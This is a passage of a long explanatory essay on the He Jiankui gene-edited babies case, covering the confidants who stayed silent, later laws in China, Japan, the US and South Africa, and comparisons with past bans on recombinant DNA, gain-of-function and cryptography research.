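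Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, met He Jiankui in early 2018. When He Jiankui said that an ethics panel had approved his plans, Porteus became angry and spent at least half an hour explaining why the experiment was wrong. Porteus urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China, heard nothing more and assumed he had talked him out of it. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said in the Associated Press article *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*.

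William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, spent many hours with He Jiankui and hoped that a personal relationship would slow him down. Hurlbut did not know that the trial had begun. When they met in June 2017, the first consent meeting was five days away, and He Jiankui did not mention it. By October 2018 Hurlbut suspected that He Jiankui had tried to start a pregnancy.

Deem was the most involved of the five and owned what he called a small stake in He Jiankui's two companies. Deem told the Associated Press that he was present when potential participants gave their consent, and that he "absolutely" thought they understood the risks. Science saw a video of the June 2017 meeting that shows Deem at the table. His lawyers later said that he did no human research on the project and did not meet anybody whose embryos the team edited.

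Deem was listed as the senior author on the paper submitted to *Nature*, according to STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019). His lawyers said he had never agreed to submit it. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* recounts a later report, which his lawyers also deny, that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects. Rice conducted an ethics investigation, and Deem left the university in 2020. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut in April 2019 but did not publish details of its review.

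Other people heard about the plan as a business proposal. In August 2017 He Jiankui asked Steve Lombardi, a former chief executive of a sequencing company, to find investors for "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. Lombardi found several interested investors, but He Jiankui withdrew before they could meet. A year later He Jiankui discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, who runs a large fertility centre in New York. Zhang says the discussions were academic and that he had nothing to do with the babies.

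It is less clear what Chinese officials knew. The university, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Health Commission all said they had known nothing. Church finds this hard to believe, given how much the state monitors its citizens, but he offers no direct evidence. In a text message that Science obtained, He Jiankui said he and a "Mayor Xie" had discussed when to announce the births. Two people close to He Jiankui identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not answer requests for comment. The message suggests that one local official knew by the autumn of 2018, but it does not show that the government approved.

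### Why they kept quiet

Some confidants did not believe that He Jiankui would go through with it, and he gave them reasons to doubt it. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, with his trial under way, he warned another audience that a single failure could kill the field. When Porteus and Hurlbut advised him against the experiment in January 2018, they did not realize that it had already begun. But doubt cannot explain why Quake, Mello and others stayed silent after they heard about the pregnancy in April 2018.

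The habits of science also discouraged reporting. Researchers share unpublished ideas because they trust colleagues not to pass them on, and peer reviewers promise confidentiality. Greely thinks that those who knew should have spoken up, but he lists the likely consequences: a broken relationship, a reputation as a snitch and perhaps a lawsuit for libel. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, accept that these consequences could be serious. They therefore rely on professional codes, which require scientists to report suspected misconduct even at some harm to themselves, rather than on the general duty to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. They add that the law doesn't generally protect private scientific correspondence as it does a patient's conversations with a doctor.

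Several confidants also had business ties to He Jiankui. Mello and Deem advised his company, which had licensed a technology that Quake invented. There is no evidence that these ties kept anyone quiet, but they made the people who knew the most about his work unreliable as a check on it.

Someone who wanted to report He Jiankui had no obvious place to go. Porteus considered telling someone but did not know whom, according to Greely. Porteus could have reported a colleague at his own university to a dean, but He Jiankui worked in another country, under rules that few Americans knew, and appeared to have a hospital's approval.

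Chen and colleagues argue that speaking up would almost certainly have made a difference, because publicity ended the experiment as soon as it came. They consider those who stayed silent somewhat complicit, though much less to blame than He Jiankui. A report in April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception, but it could well have prevented the third birth, because the second woman was still in early pregnancy that November.

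### The registry entry

He Jiankui exposed his own experiment by registering it. *Nature* requires authors to enter any human trial in a public registry before they submit a paper on it. On 8 November 2018, after the twins were born, he posted a description of his trial on the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, along with its ethics approval and some genetic data, without telling Ferrell. About 11 days later the team submitted their paper to *Nature*, whose editors at first thought it worth sending to reviewers, according to three people cited in MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

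Regalado, a reporter at the same magazine, found the registry documents. They described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women, and included results of genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born, and He Jiankui declined to comment when Regalado reached him by phone. Regalado published on 25 November, two days before the Hong Kong summit opened. The Associated Press, which had photographed the laboratory in October and was holding its story, then reported the births, and He Jiankui released his unfinished videos.

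According to Chen and colleagues, the state-run *People's Daily Online* at first called the births a historic breakthrough, then deleted the item as condemnation spread abroad. *Nature* dropped the paper within a day of the news because the university had disowned the research. The medical journal *JAMA* then sent it to 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number, and rejected it in January, according to Church, who was one of them. By then, the authorities had seized He Jiankui's laboratory and data. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

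A rule meant to keep medical trials honest helped the press expose a trial that He Jiankui had hidden. But the registry entry came about 20 months after the application for ethics approval and a month after the births. He Jiankui was going to announce the babies anyway, so Regalado's story brought the news forward by a month or two. The rule applied to him only because he wanted to publish in *Nature*, and a clinic selling edited embryos to private customers would not have that reason to register.

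### The claim to have followed the 2017 criteria

The evening after the story broke, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the 2017 report, asked He Jiankui whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he said. The facts do not support this claim for most of the ten criteria.

The embryos did not have HIV, and there are simpler ways to avoid catching it, although the infection is serious and Church called the goal of preventing it justifiable. The edited gene was also supposed to be one that causes a serious disease or strongly predisposes people to it, but He Jiankui disabled the ordinary, healthy version of CCR5. The committee also required edits to produce a common, healthy version of the gene, and his did not. The natural deletion is not found in China, and the twins received new variants whose effects nobody knew. People without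 a working CCR5 gene also face a higher risk of dying from flu.

He Jiankui's team could have tested the new variants before starting a pregnancy but chose not to. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the team could have made the same edits in immune cells in the laboratory and exposed those cells to HIV. The trial also lacked rigorous oversight and transparency, because its certificate was forged and it appeared in a registry only after the births.

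He came closest to meeting the committee's criteria on long-term care. He planned to monitor the children's health until they turned 18, and longer if they agreed, and to pay for their insurance, but the committee had asked for plans covering several generations. He spoke publicly against using editing to raise intelligence, but he had told Lombardi that he wanted to move on from CCR5 to genes linked to heart disease and other conditions. That aim is hard to reconcile with the committee's demand for safeguards against further uses.

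Some critics nevertheless blame the committee. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that scientific leaders failed to draw a bright enough line and so "contributed to this". Charo doubts that He Jiankui would have stopped if her committee had called for a moratorium instead. According to the investigators, the project began in June 2016, eight months before the report came out, which supports her view. The report may still have encouraged him, and he could use it to defend himself, but he could not have met its conditions even on a generous reading.

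### Somewhere to report, somewhere to register

After the scandal, the presidents of three national academies called for an international mechanism for scientists to raise concerns about research that breaks accepted standards. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) took up the idea in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, arguing that reporting such experiments is part of a scientist's duty to keep research trustworthy and that a dedicated body would make it clear whom to tell.

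Such a body would probably have helped Porteus, who objected to the plan but did not know where to report it. It would have done less about people who wanted the experiment to succeed or preferred not to hear about it. Greely supports a duty to report in principle, with legal protection for those who act in good faith, but he sees practical problems. Somebody has to decide how strong a suspicion must be before a scientist has to report it, and somebody has to separate serious reports from those sent by jealous rivals, a job Greely wonders who would want.

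The World Health Organization (WHO) started with a registry. In March 2019 its expert committee asked for a better way to collect details of planned and current research, and in August it approved a first phase covering clinical trials of both heritable and non-heritable editing. The committee called failure to register "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science". Its experts also proposed that journals refuse papers from unregistered projects, which would extend the kind of rule that led to He Jiankui's exposure.

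Anyone can search the registry, but it takes its entries from existing trial registries, so it shows only what researchers have already declared elsewhere. WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* still describes the first phase as a pilot and leaves embryo editing research to a second phase. He Jiankui practised on hundreds of embryos before he started a pregnancy, and a record of that work could have prompted questions earlier. The entries also vary in usefulness. *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* examines trials drawn largely from the registry in 2020.

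No international reporting body like the one Schaefer and colleagues proposed appears to be operating. WHO's committee studied how whistleblowers might help, but the results WHO highlights are the registry, a governance framework, recommendations and a policy statement. A scientist who heard today what Porteus heard in 2018 could tell a Chinese regulator, the researcher's university or a journalist, and of these only a journalist is known to have exposed He Jiankui.

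## Which laws followed, and have they held?

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also sentenced two colleagues from medical institutes in Guangdong, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou, the embryologist who had injected the CRISPR tool, received 18 months with a two-year reprieve. All three pleaded guilty.

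The charge was illegal medical practice, since no specific crime existed. It applied only because none of the three defendants was a qualified doctor, and it would not have covered a licensed fertility doctor who transferred the same embryos. He Jiankui was sentenced to three years, the maximum for the basic offence. Chinese courts could impose a longer term only if the illegal practice had seriously harmed or killed a patient.

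He Jiankui's fine was 100 times the maximum a clinic could be fined under the 2001 rules on assisted reproduction. China Daily (2020) reports that he received a lifetime ban from research in the field, but the official terms were narrower. The health authorities barred him from working in assisted reproduction, and the science authorities barred him from receiving public research grants or permits to use human genetic material. Neither ban covered privately funded laboratory work in general.

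### China makes the transfer a crime

China's legislature closed the gap a year later by adopting Amendment XI to the Criminal Law on 26 December 2020. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. A new provision under Article 336, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. According to Legal Era, serious cases carry up to three years in prison and more serious ones carry three to seven years, with a fine in both.

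Somebody who repeated He Jiankui's experiment might get a sentence no longer than his. A court could exceed three years only if it put the case in the higher category, and the provision does not define where that category begins. The larger change is that prosecutors now need to prove that somebody transferred an edited embryo, and no longer have to show that the defendant lacked a medical licence.

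The crime begins at the transfer, so editing an embryo in a dish is still legal. Scientists had drawn this clear line in 2015, but the law's wording leaves some cases in doubt. If a laboratory edits sperm and uses it to fertilize an ordinary egg, a defence lawyer could argue that nobody edited the embryo. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) predicts that new techniques will keep producing conduct that the law does not clearly cover, because legislators revise it slowly. It also predicts problems with evidence, since proving an edit takes specialized data that the suspect usually holds, and with supervision, which several departments share.

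It is also unclear what the crime is meant to protect. Ye notes in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* that the legislature explained the provision only briefly and that no other country had had a case to learn from. The answer could affect sentencing, because an edit that harms neither the patient nor the child would look less serious if the law protects them than if it protects the human gene pool.

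Two further sets of rules cover the work that comes before a transfer. Since December 2023, researchers who alter the nuclear DNA of human embryos have needed a review by outside experts after their own institution's ethics committee has reviewed the work. In July 2024 the science ministry issued ethics guidelines on human genome editing. They permit embryo editing research within limits but rule out clinical research on heritable editing for now, though this could be reconsidered once the risks are understood and society broadly agrees. Like the 2003 guidelines that He Jiankui ignored, they carry no penalties of their own.

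China's cabinet, the State Council, added administrative penalties in its *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026. The regulation covers new biomedical techniques in general, including altering a human egg, sperm or embryo and then implanting it. It bans clinical research on any technique that national rules prohibit or that raises "significant ethical issues". A hospital that breaks this ban faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan. It is also barred from this kind of research for five years and may lose its licence. The managers and staff responsible face personal fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and a research ban of ten years to life.

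The maximum fine for a hospital is more than 300 times the old one. Hospitals depend on a licence and on income from ordinary patients, so they have more to lose than an ambitious scientist does. Penalising them may therefore work better than giving the scientist a longer prison term.

Several of the regulation's other requirements would have stood in He Jiankui's way:

- Only hospitals of the top grade can run such trials, and the lead researcher must be a licensed senior doctor who works mainly at that hospital. He was a physicist at a university.
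- The hospital must send its ethics approval and proof of funding to the national health authority within five working days of passing review, and the authority publishes basic details of the trial. He posted his approval about 20 months after applying for it.
- A hospital that asks another organization for cells, technical help or volunteers has to tell it the purpose of the trial and whether the trial is on file. Some of the staff who treated his patients thought they were assisting with ordinary IVF.
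- Health departments have to publish a telephone number and an email address for reports, keep the informant's identity confidential and pay a reward if the report proves true.

The first three measures constrain people who file their trials. Someone can still forge a filing, but a partner hospital can now look for it in a public database, which is easier than checking whether a committee met. The reward is the only measure designed to expose a trial that nobody has filed. It gives embryologists and nurses a reason to report one, but it would have been of little use to the foreign scientists who knew about the pregnancy in 2018 unless they were willing to contact a Chinese health office.

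Health departments at the county level and above enforce the regulation. They can enter a site, copy records and seal equipment. The regulation applies only within China, but the Criminal Law generally covers Chinese citizens abroad too. A Chinese scientist who transferred edited embryos in a foreign clinic could therefore face prosecution at home, if the authorities found out.

### Japan regulates the laboratory as well

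Until 2026 Japan relied on research guidelines with no criminal penalties. On 17 July that year its parliament passed a law against transferring edited embryos to the womb of a woman or an animal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen (roughly $65,000), or both. The law does not take effect until 24 July 2027, according to the government's notice to prefectures and cities (厚生労働省・こども家庭庁・文部科学省, *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について（通知）*, 2026).

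The Japanese definition is more careful than the Chinese one. It covers edited embryos, edited sperm and eggs, embryos made from those, and any embryo that results when one of these embryos splits. A lawyer would therefore have much less room to argue that an embryo made with edited sperm is not an edited embryo. The definition also lets the government add techniques that change how genes are expressed without changing the DNA sequence. The only exception to the ban on transfer is for animals, when a placenta cannot begin to form.

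Research on edited embryos stays legal, but scientists must first submit a plan to the government for each intended use, including the number of embryos and the method. The health minister, the science minister and the prime minister share responsibility, depending on the purpose of the research. Scientists must then wait 60 days, unless the ministers shorten the period. During that time the ministers can order them to change or drop the plan, and the ministers can also intervene later if the work departs from official guidelines. Editing embryos without notice carries up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. Starting before the 60 days are over carries up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

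Prosecutors in Japan will therefore be able to act before anyone is pregnant. If police find edited embryos in a laboratory that has filed no plan, prosecutors will not have to prove that the scientist meant to transfer them. In China, the same discovery might lead only to an administrative inquiry. Requiring plans in advance also creates a record of who has the skills to edit embryos.

The inspection powers have a serious gap, though. Officials can enter an office or laboratory and question staff only if the owner has notified them of edited embryos. If the owner has not notified them, the police would need grounds for a criminal investigation. In a resolution attached to the bill, legislators asked the government to set up a channel for tips about unreported work and to share information with investigators, to prevent secret transfers (厚生労働省, *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律（令和８年7月17日成立）の概要*, 2026).

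The law is also weak on exports. Anyone who sends an edited embryo abroad must report it promptly afterwards, but the export itself does not require a plan and a waiting period. The ministers could still restrict exports through the guidelines, which they were writing in late 2026. In October the science ministry opened a consultation on revising five existing guidelines on embryo and stem cell research and abolishing a sixth, according to 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止 11月30日まで意見募集* (2026).

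Japan's government has to review the law within five years of its taking effect, and the resolution asks it to keep studying clinical use as safety, foreign practice and public opinion change. Lander's group proposed a similar ban in 2019, with a date for reconsidering it, but the Japanese ban stays in force if the review produces no agreement.

### The United States and South Africa: rules without a new crime

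Congress has renewed the American budget rider repeatedly since 2015. Normally, a company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the FDA and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to review embryo-editing trials, and it also treats any application for one as never received, so the 30 days never start. Without that second provision, a trial could have gone ahead because the FDA hadn't objected.

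The rider contains no prison term or fine. Someone who transferred an edited embryo without an application would break the ordinary law on unapproved drugs, which the FDA enforces. The rider also does not restrict privately funded research on embryo editing.

In May 2019, six months after He Jiankui's announcement, a House subcommittee left the rider out of its spending bill, partly because the rider also blocks a treatment for mitochondrial disease. The full committee put it back in June. A permanent law would be harder to lose by accident, but annual renewal gives Congress a regular chance to reconsider, which critics of permanent bans had wanted.

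South Africa briefly moved the other way when its National Health Research Ethics Council published research guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing. The section set conditions such as a strong medical justification and long-term monitoring, which Françoise Baylis and other critics read as permission. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision.

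South African law remained unclear after the withdrawal. Section 57 of the National Health Act bans reproductive cloning, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, but it defines cloning broadly, as manipulating genetic material to reproduce a human being. That definition might cover heritable editing, though most people would not call it cloning. The council says that neither the Act nor its own 2024 guidelines authorized heritable editing as therapy. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argues that the constitution protects reproductive autonomy and that the state would have to justify restricting it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that the cloning ban covers editing, and a scientist who wanted to comply could not be sure what the law forbids.

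### Who has tried since

Nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child since He Jiankui's three. This is only partly reassuring, because a clinic and a couple who both wanted secrecy could probably keep it. Still, eight years have passed, and the people who have openly discussed creating another such child have so far not transferred an edited embryo to a uterus.

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist who ran a gene-editing laboratory at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, came closest. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he wanted to repeat the CCR5 edit, possibly before the end of the year. He planned to work with women whose HIV did not respond well to drugs. They could pass the virus to a child during pregnancy or birth, so his medical case was stronger than He Jiankui's.

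Rebrikov soon changed his target to GJB2, a gene in which mutations cause deafness. He looked for couples in which both partners had two faulty copies and were therefore deaf. All their children would be deaf, so testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one could not help them. By autumn he was practising on eggs from women without the mutation. He said he would not transfer an embryo without official approval. In October the Russian health ministry called such use of gene editing premature, and no transfer followed.

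Rebrikov had the skill, access to a clinic and a public commitment to the plan. Russian law on edited embryos was vague, yet he did not go ahead, which suggests that a clear criminal law is not always necessary to stop such a person. However, he worked in a state institution, and a ministry that funds and regulates a clinic hardly needs a criminal court to stop a project there. Officials also knew about his plan because he had announced it. His case is good evidence that a regulator can stop a researcher who asks first, but it has little bearing on one who proceeds without asking.

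He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and set up a laboratory in Beijing. He first spoke of developing gene therapies for muscular dystrophy, which would not be heritable. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos to carry a rare variant that appears to protect against Alzheimer's disease. He planned to use mouse embryos first and then human embryos that could not develop into a baby, and he said that nobody would start a pregnancy. The plan was therefore compatible with the criminal law, which applies only when an edited embryo is implanted. The drawback of this limit is that the one person known to have implanted edited embryos can go on improving the technique.

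In the United States the interest has become commercial. At least three start-ups have worked towards heritable editing since 2025:

- Origin Genomics, a New York company formerly called Manhattan Genomics, wants to edit disease-causing genes in embryos. It aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Cathy Tie, its founder and chief executive, has been testing the repair technology on cells, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.
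- Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, a CRISPR scientist, said it would study safety before deciding whether to go further.
- Bootstrap Bio, in California, has founders who are interested in enhancing traits as well as in preventing disease.

None of these companies has announced an embryo transfer. Their existence weakens one explanation for the laws' good record, that nobody with money is interested. Preventive alone raised about five times the start-up money that He Jiankui received from China's recruitment programme. But that money also makes the companies visible, because it comes with named founders, investors and American bank accounts. They also need a regulator's approval to sell anything at home, so they have good reasons to lobby for a change in the rules before they consider breaking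 them.

It could also go elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at countries where embryo editing might be allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. According to Wits University, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing. But a clinic may not need explicit permission. Ten of the countries that Baylis and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had no relevant policy, and others had unclear policies.

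The fertility industry has used this kind of gap before. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor who later discussed opening a clinic with He Jiankui, announced the birth of a boy with mitochondrial DNA from a donor. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own small set of genes, and the boy's mother carried a mutation in those genes that had killed two of her children. Zhang's team moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg. They made the embryo in New York but transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules. The following year the FDA wrote to him that he could not lawfully continue doing this and should stop marketing the procedure. By then the child was more than a year old, and nobody prosecuted Zhang.

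A ban that applies only to transfers can fail if the laboratory work is legal in one country and the transfer is legal in another, because frozen embryos are easy to move between them. Japan's reporting duty would at least leave a record. The American rider applies to FDA applications, which a company that transferred its embryos abroad would have no reason to file.

### Did the rules cause the restraint?

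Scientists and clinics may have held back because the expected penalty is high, because the gain is small, or both. If the gain is small, the laws have been easy to enforce.

Poor safety is one reason to think the gain is small. Testing a few cells cannot rule out mosaicism, where only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Wits University gives the example of an edit to prevent liver disease, which would fail if the unedited cells formed the liver. In ordinary embryo testing, by contrast, the inherited mutation is normally present in all the cells or in none.

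CRISPR can also damage an embryo's chromosomes, which is worse than a missed edit. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported trying to correct a mutation that causes blindness. About half the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryos then lost part or all of the chromosome. By 2026 researchers at Columbia were testing base editing, which chemically converts one DNA letter into another without cutting through both strands. This should avoid much of the damage, but it can change neighbouring letters by mistake and does not by itself guarantee the same result in every cell. A clinic that sold edited babies today would risk producing a sick child, and the lawsuit and publicity might harm the clinic more than the fine.

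The medical need is also small, because embryo testing already lets most at-risk couples select an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being unaffected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. If one parent has one copy of a dominant mutation, such as the one for Huntington's disease, half the embryos are unaffected on average, and the chance of having none among five is one in 32. Couples who produce only one or two embryos have worse odds, but another cycle of IVF usually costs less than an experimental edit and is certainly safer. Editing offers something new mainly to the very rare couples, like Rebrikov's, who cannot have an unaffected child together.

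Parents who want taller or cleverer children might add to the demand for germline editing, but nobody can yet make such edits. Thousands of variants have small effects on these traits, and scientists often do not know which variants are causal. American companies already sell tests that rank embryos by their predicted risk of common diseases, and some rank them by predicted intelligence. Choosing among a handful of embryos brings modest and uncertain gains, but the service is legal and does not alter the embryo's DNA.

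These explanations fit the timing better than the criminal laws do. China's specific offence dates from 2021 and Japan's is not yet in force, but nobody is known to have followed He Jiankui in 2019 or 2020, before either law applied. France and the United Kingdom had long prison terms for years before 2018 and recorded no violations, but most countries with weaker rules recorded none either. One known offender worldwide is too few to measure how much deterrence an extra year in prison adds.

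Mitochondrial donation nevertheless suggests that the rules matter. It takes equipment and embryology skills similar to those for heritable editing, and the medical need is also small. The United Kingdom legalized it under licence in 2015, while the American rider blocked it. Within a few years of Zhang's announcement, a clinic in Kyiv and a team in Athens, working where the law did not forbid it, had used versions of it to treat ordinary infertility, despite little evidence that it worked. Heritable editing has not spread in the same way, although the tool is cheap and has been available for more than a decade.

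Doctors had better reason to expect a healthy child from mitochondrial donation than from germline editing, because donation replaces whole mitochondria without cutting any DNA and British regulators had spent years examining its safety. This must partly explain why clinics offered donation but not editing. But clinics in Kyiv and Athens offered donation even though its benefits were doubtful, so doubts about benefits are unlikely to be the only reason no clinic offered editing. Near-universal disapproval and the fear of losing a licence probably also deterred them.

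If so, the restraint depends mostly on fertility clinics, which have less to gain from being first than a scientist who expects fame.

The laws have not yet been tested against a method that reliably works. Better base editors would increase the benefits of editing and weaken the safety argument for the bans. The first people to ask for an exception would probably be couples with a serious disease and no unaffected embryos, and legislators would find it hard to refuse them. Enhancement would be a harder test, because parents would have no legal substitute if they wanted a variant that neither of them carries, such as the Alzheimer's variant that He Jiankui wants to study. Embryo screening can choose only among variants the parents already have, whereas editing could add new ones.

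## Have bans on other cheap research held?

Bans on heritable genome editing have a good record, but few people have wanted it so far, so bans on research in greater demand may not work as well. Four American restrictions on other research allow a comparison. Two covered laboratory work with microbes, and two covered information: encryption software and the design of nuclear weapons.

### The recombinant DNA pause

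In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, held off on experiments with DNA that included tumour virus genes after a colleague worried that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Others moved ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

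In July 1974, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment, in a *Science* letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings that bacteria exchange. Scientists could still insert other animal DNA into bacteria, but the group asked them to weigh such plans carefully.

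The group had no power to enforce its request, and it conceded that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed". The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people who had developed it were among those giving up experiments. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody expected a long wait.

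That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules. NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched precautions to risk. For the most dangerous experiments, scientists needed airlocks and had to shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only one cell in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

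NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the guidelines. It had no such power over companies and foreign laboratories, although many followed the rules voluntarily. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that made the guidelines binding on everyone who did such research there.

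Some researchers moved their work or changed their methods. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so it took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site. Scientists working with the new company Genentech built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells. The guidelines restricted synthetic DNA less, and Genentech's team made human insulin first.

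By then the rules were already loosening, because experience suggested that the dangers were small. The restriction therefore never had to hold for long against people who expected to profit from breaking it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. The new policy would still apply only to institutions NIH supports.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

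Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments make viruses more harmful or more transmissible, as in two studies of H5N1 bird flu published in 2012. Supporters say such experiments help predict how a virus might evolve and help prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic, and some think safer methods could bring the same benefits.

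In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. NIH sent 18 letters about affected projects to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In its answers to common questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said that work under federal contracts had stopped, but that the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants and for anyone with private or foreign funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

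Even for federally funded research, people disputed what the pause covered. Researchers on an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China took spike proteins from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells. The altered viruses could infect human cells, but so could the original. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not cover the study, and critics still disagree.

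Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted 38 months. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system of case-by-case review, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) let applications resume. During the pause, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, looked for important mutations without using live virus. He told CIDRAP that he now planned to test them in viruses (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause had delayed those tests but had not ended his research programme. Nobody outside the federal grant system had to report such experiments, so it is hard to know whether other researchers moved theirs outside it.

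President Trump revived the restriction in May 2025 with the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It cut off federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and called for a suspension elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy and 180 days to produce a plan for research that isn't federally funded.

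NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organization, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, protested on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostics. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. If both complaints were right, the order was stopping some useful research while NIH still funded some of the work it was meant to stop.

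The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Institutions with federal life-science funding must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. According to a footnote, stopping such research at every American organization would require a new law.

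Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thinks agencies' interpretations of the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined about 7,000 papers on research that adds or removes functions in microbes. It found that scientists often do both in the same study and cannot always predict which will result. About a fifth of the papers relied on an old technique that needs no gene-editing tools, so controls on those tools would not affect that research.

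### Cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Americans could use any encryption software within the country, but they needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The State Department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency. Illegal export carried up to ten years in prison.

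The rules also threatened research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that publishing papers on cryptography might count as illegal export. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his work at a conference that autumn anyway. The year before, he and Whitfield Diffie had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found the same idea several years earlier and kept it secret, but Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently.

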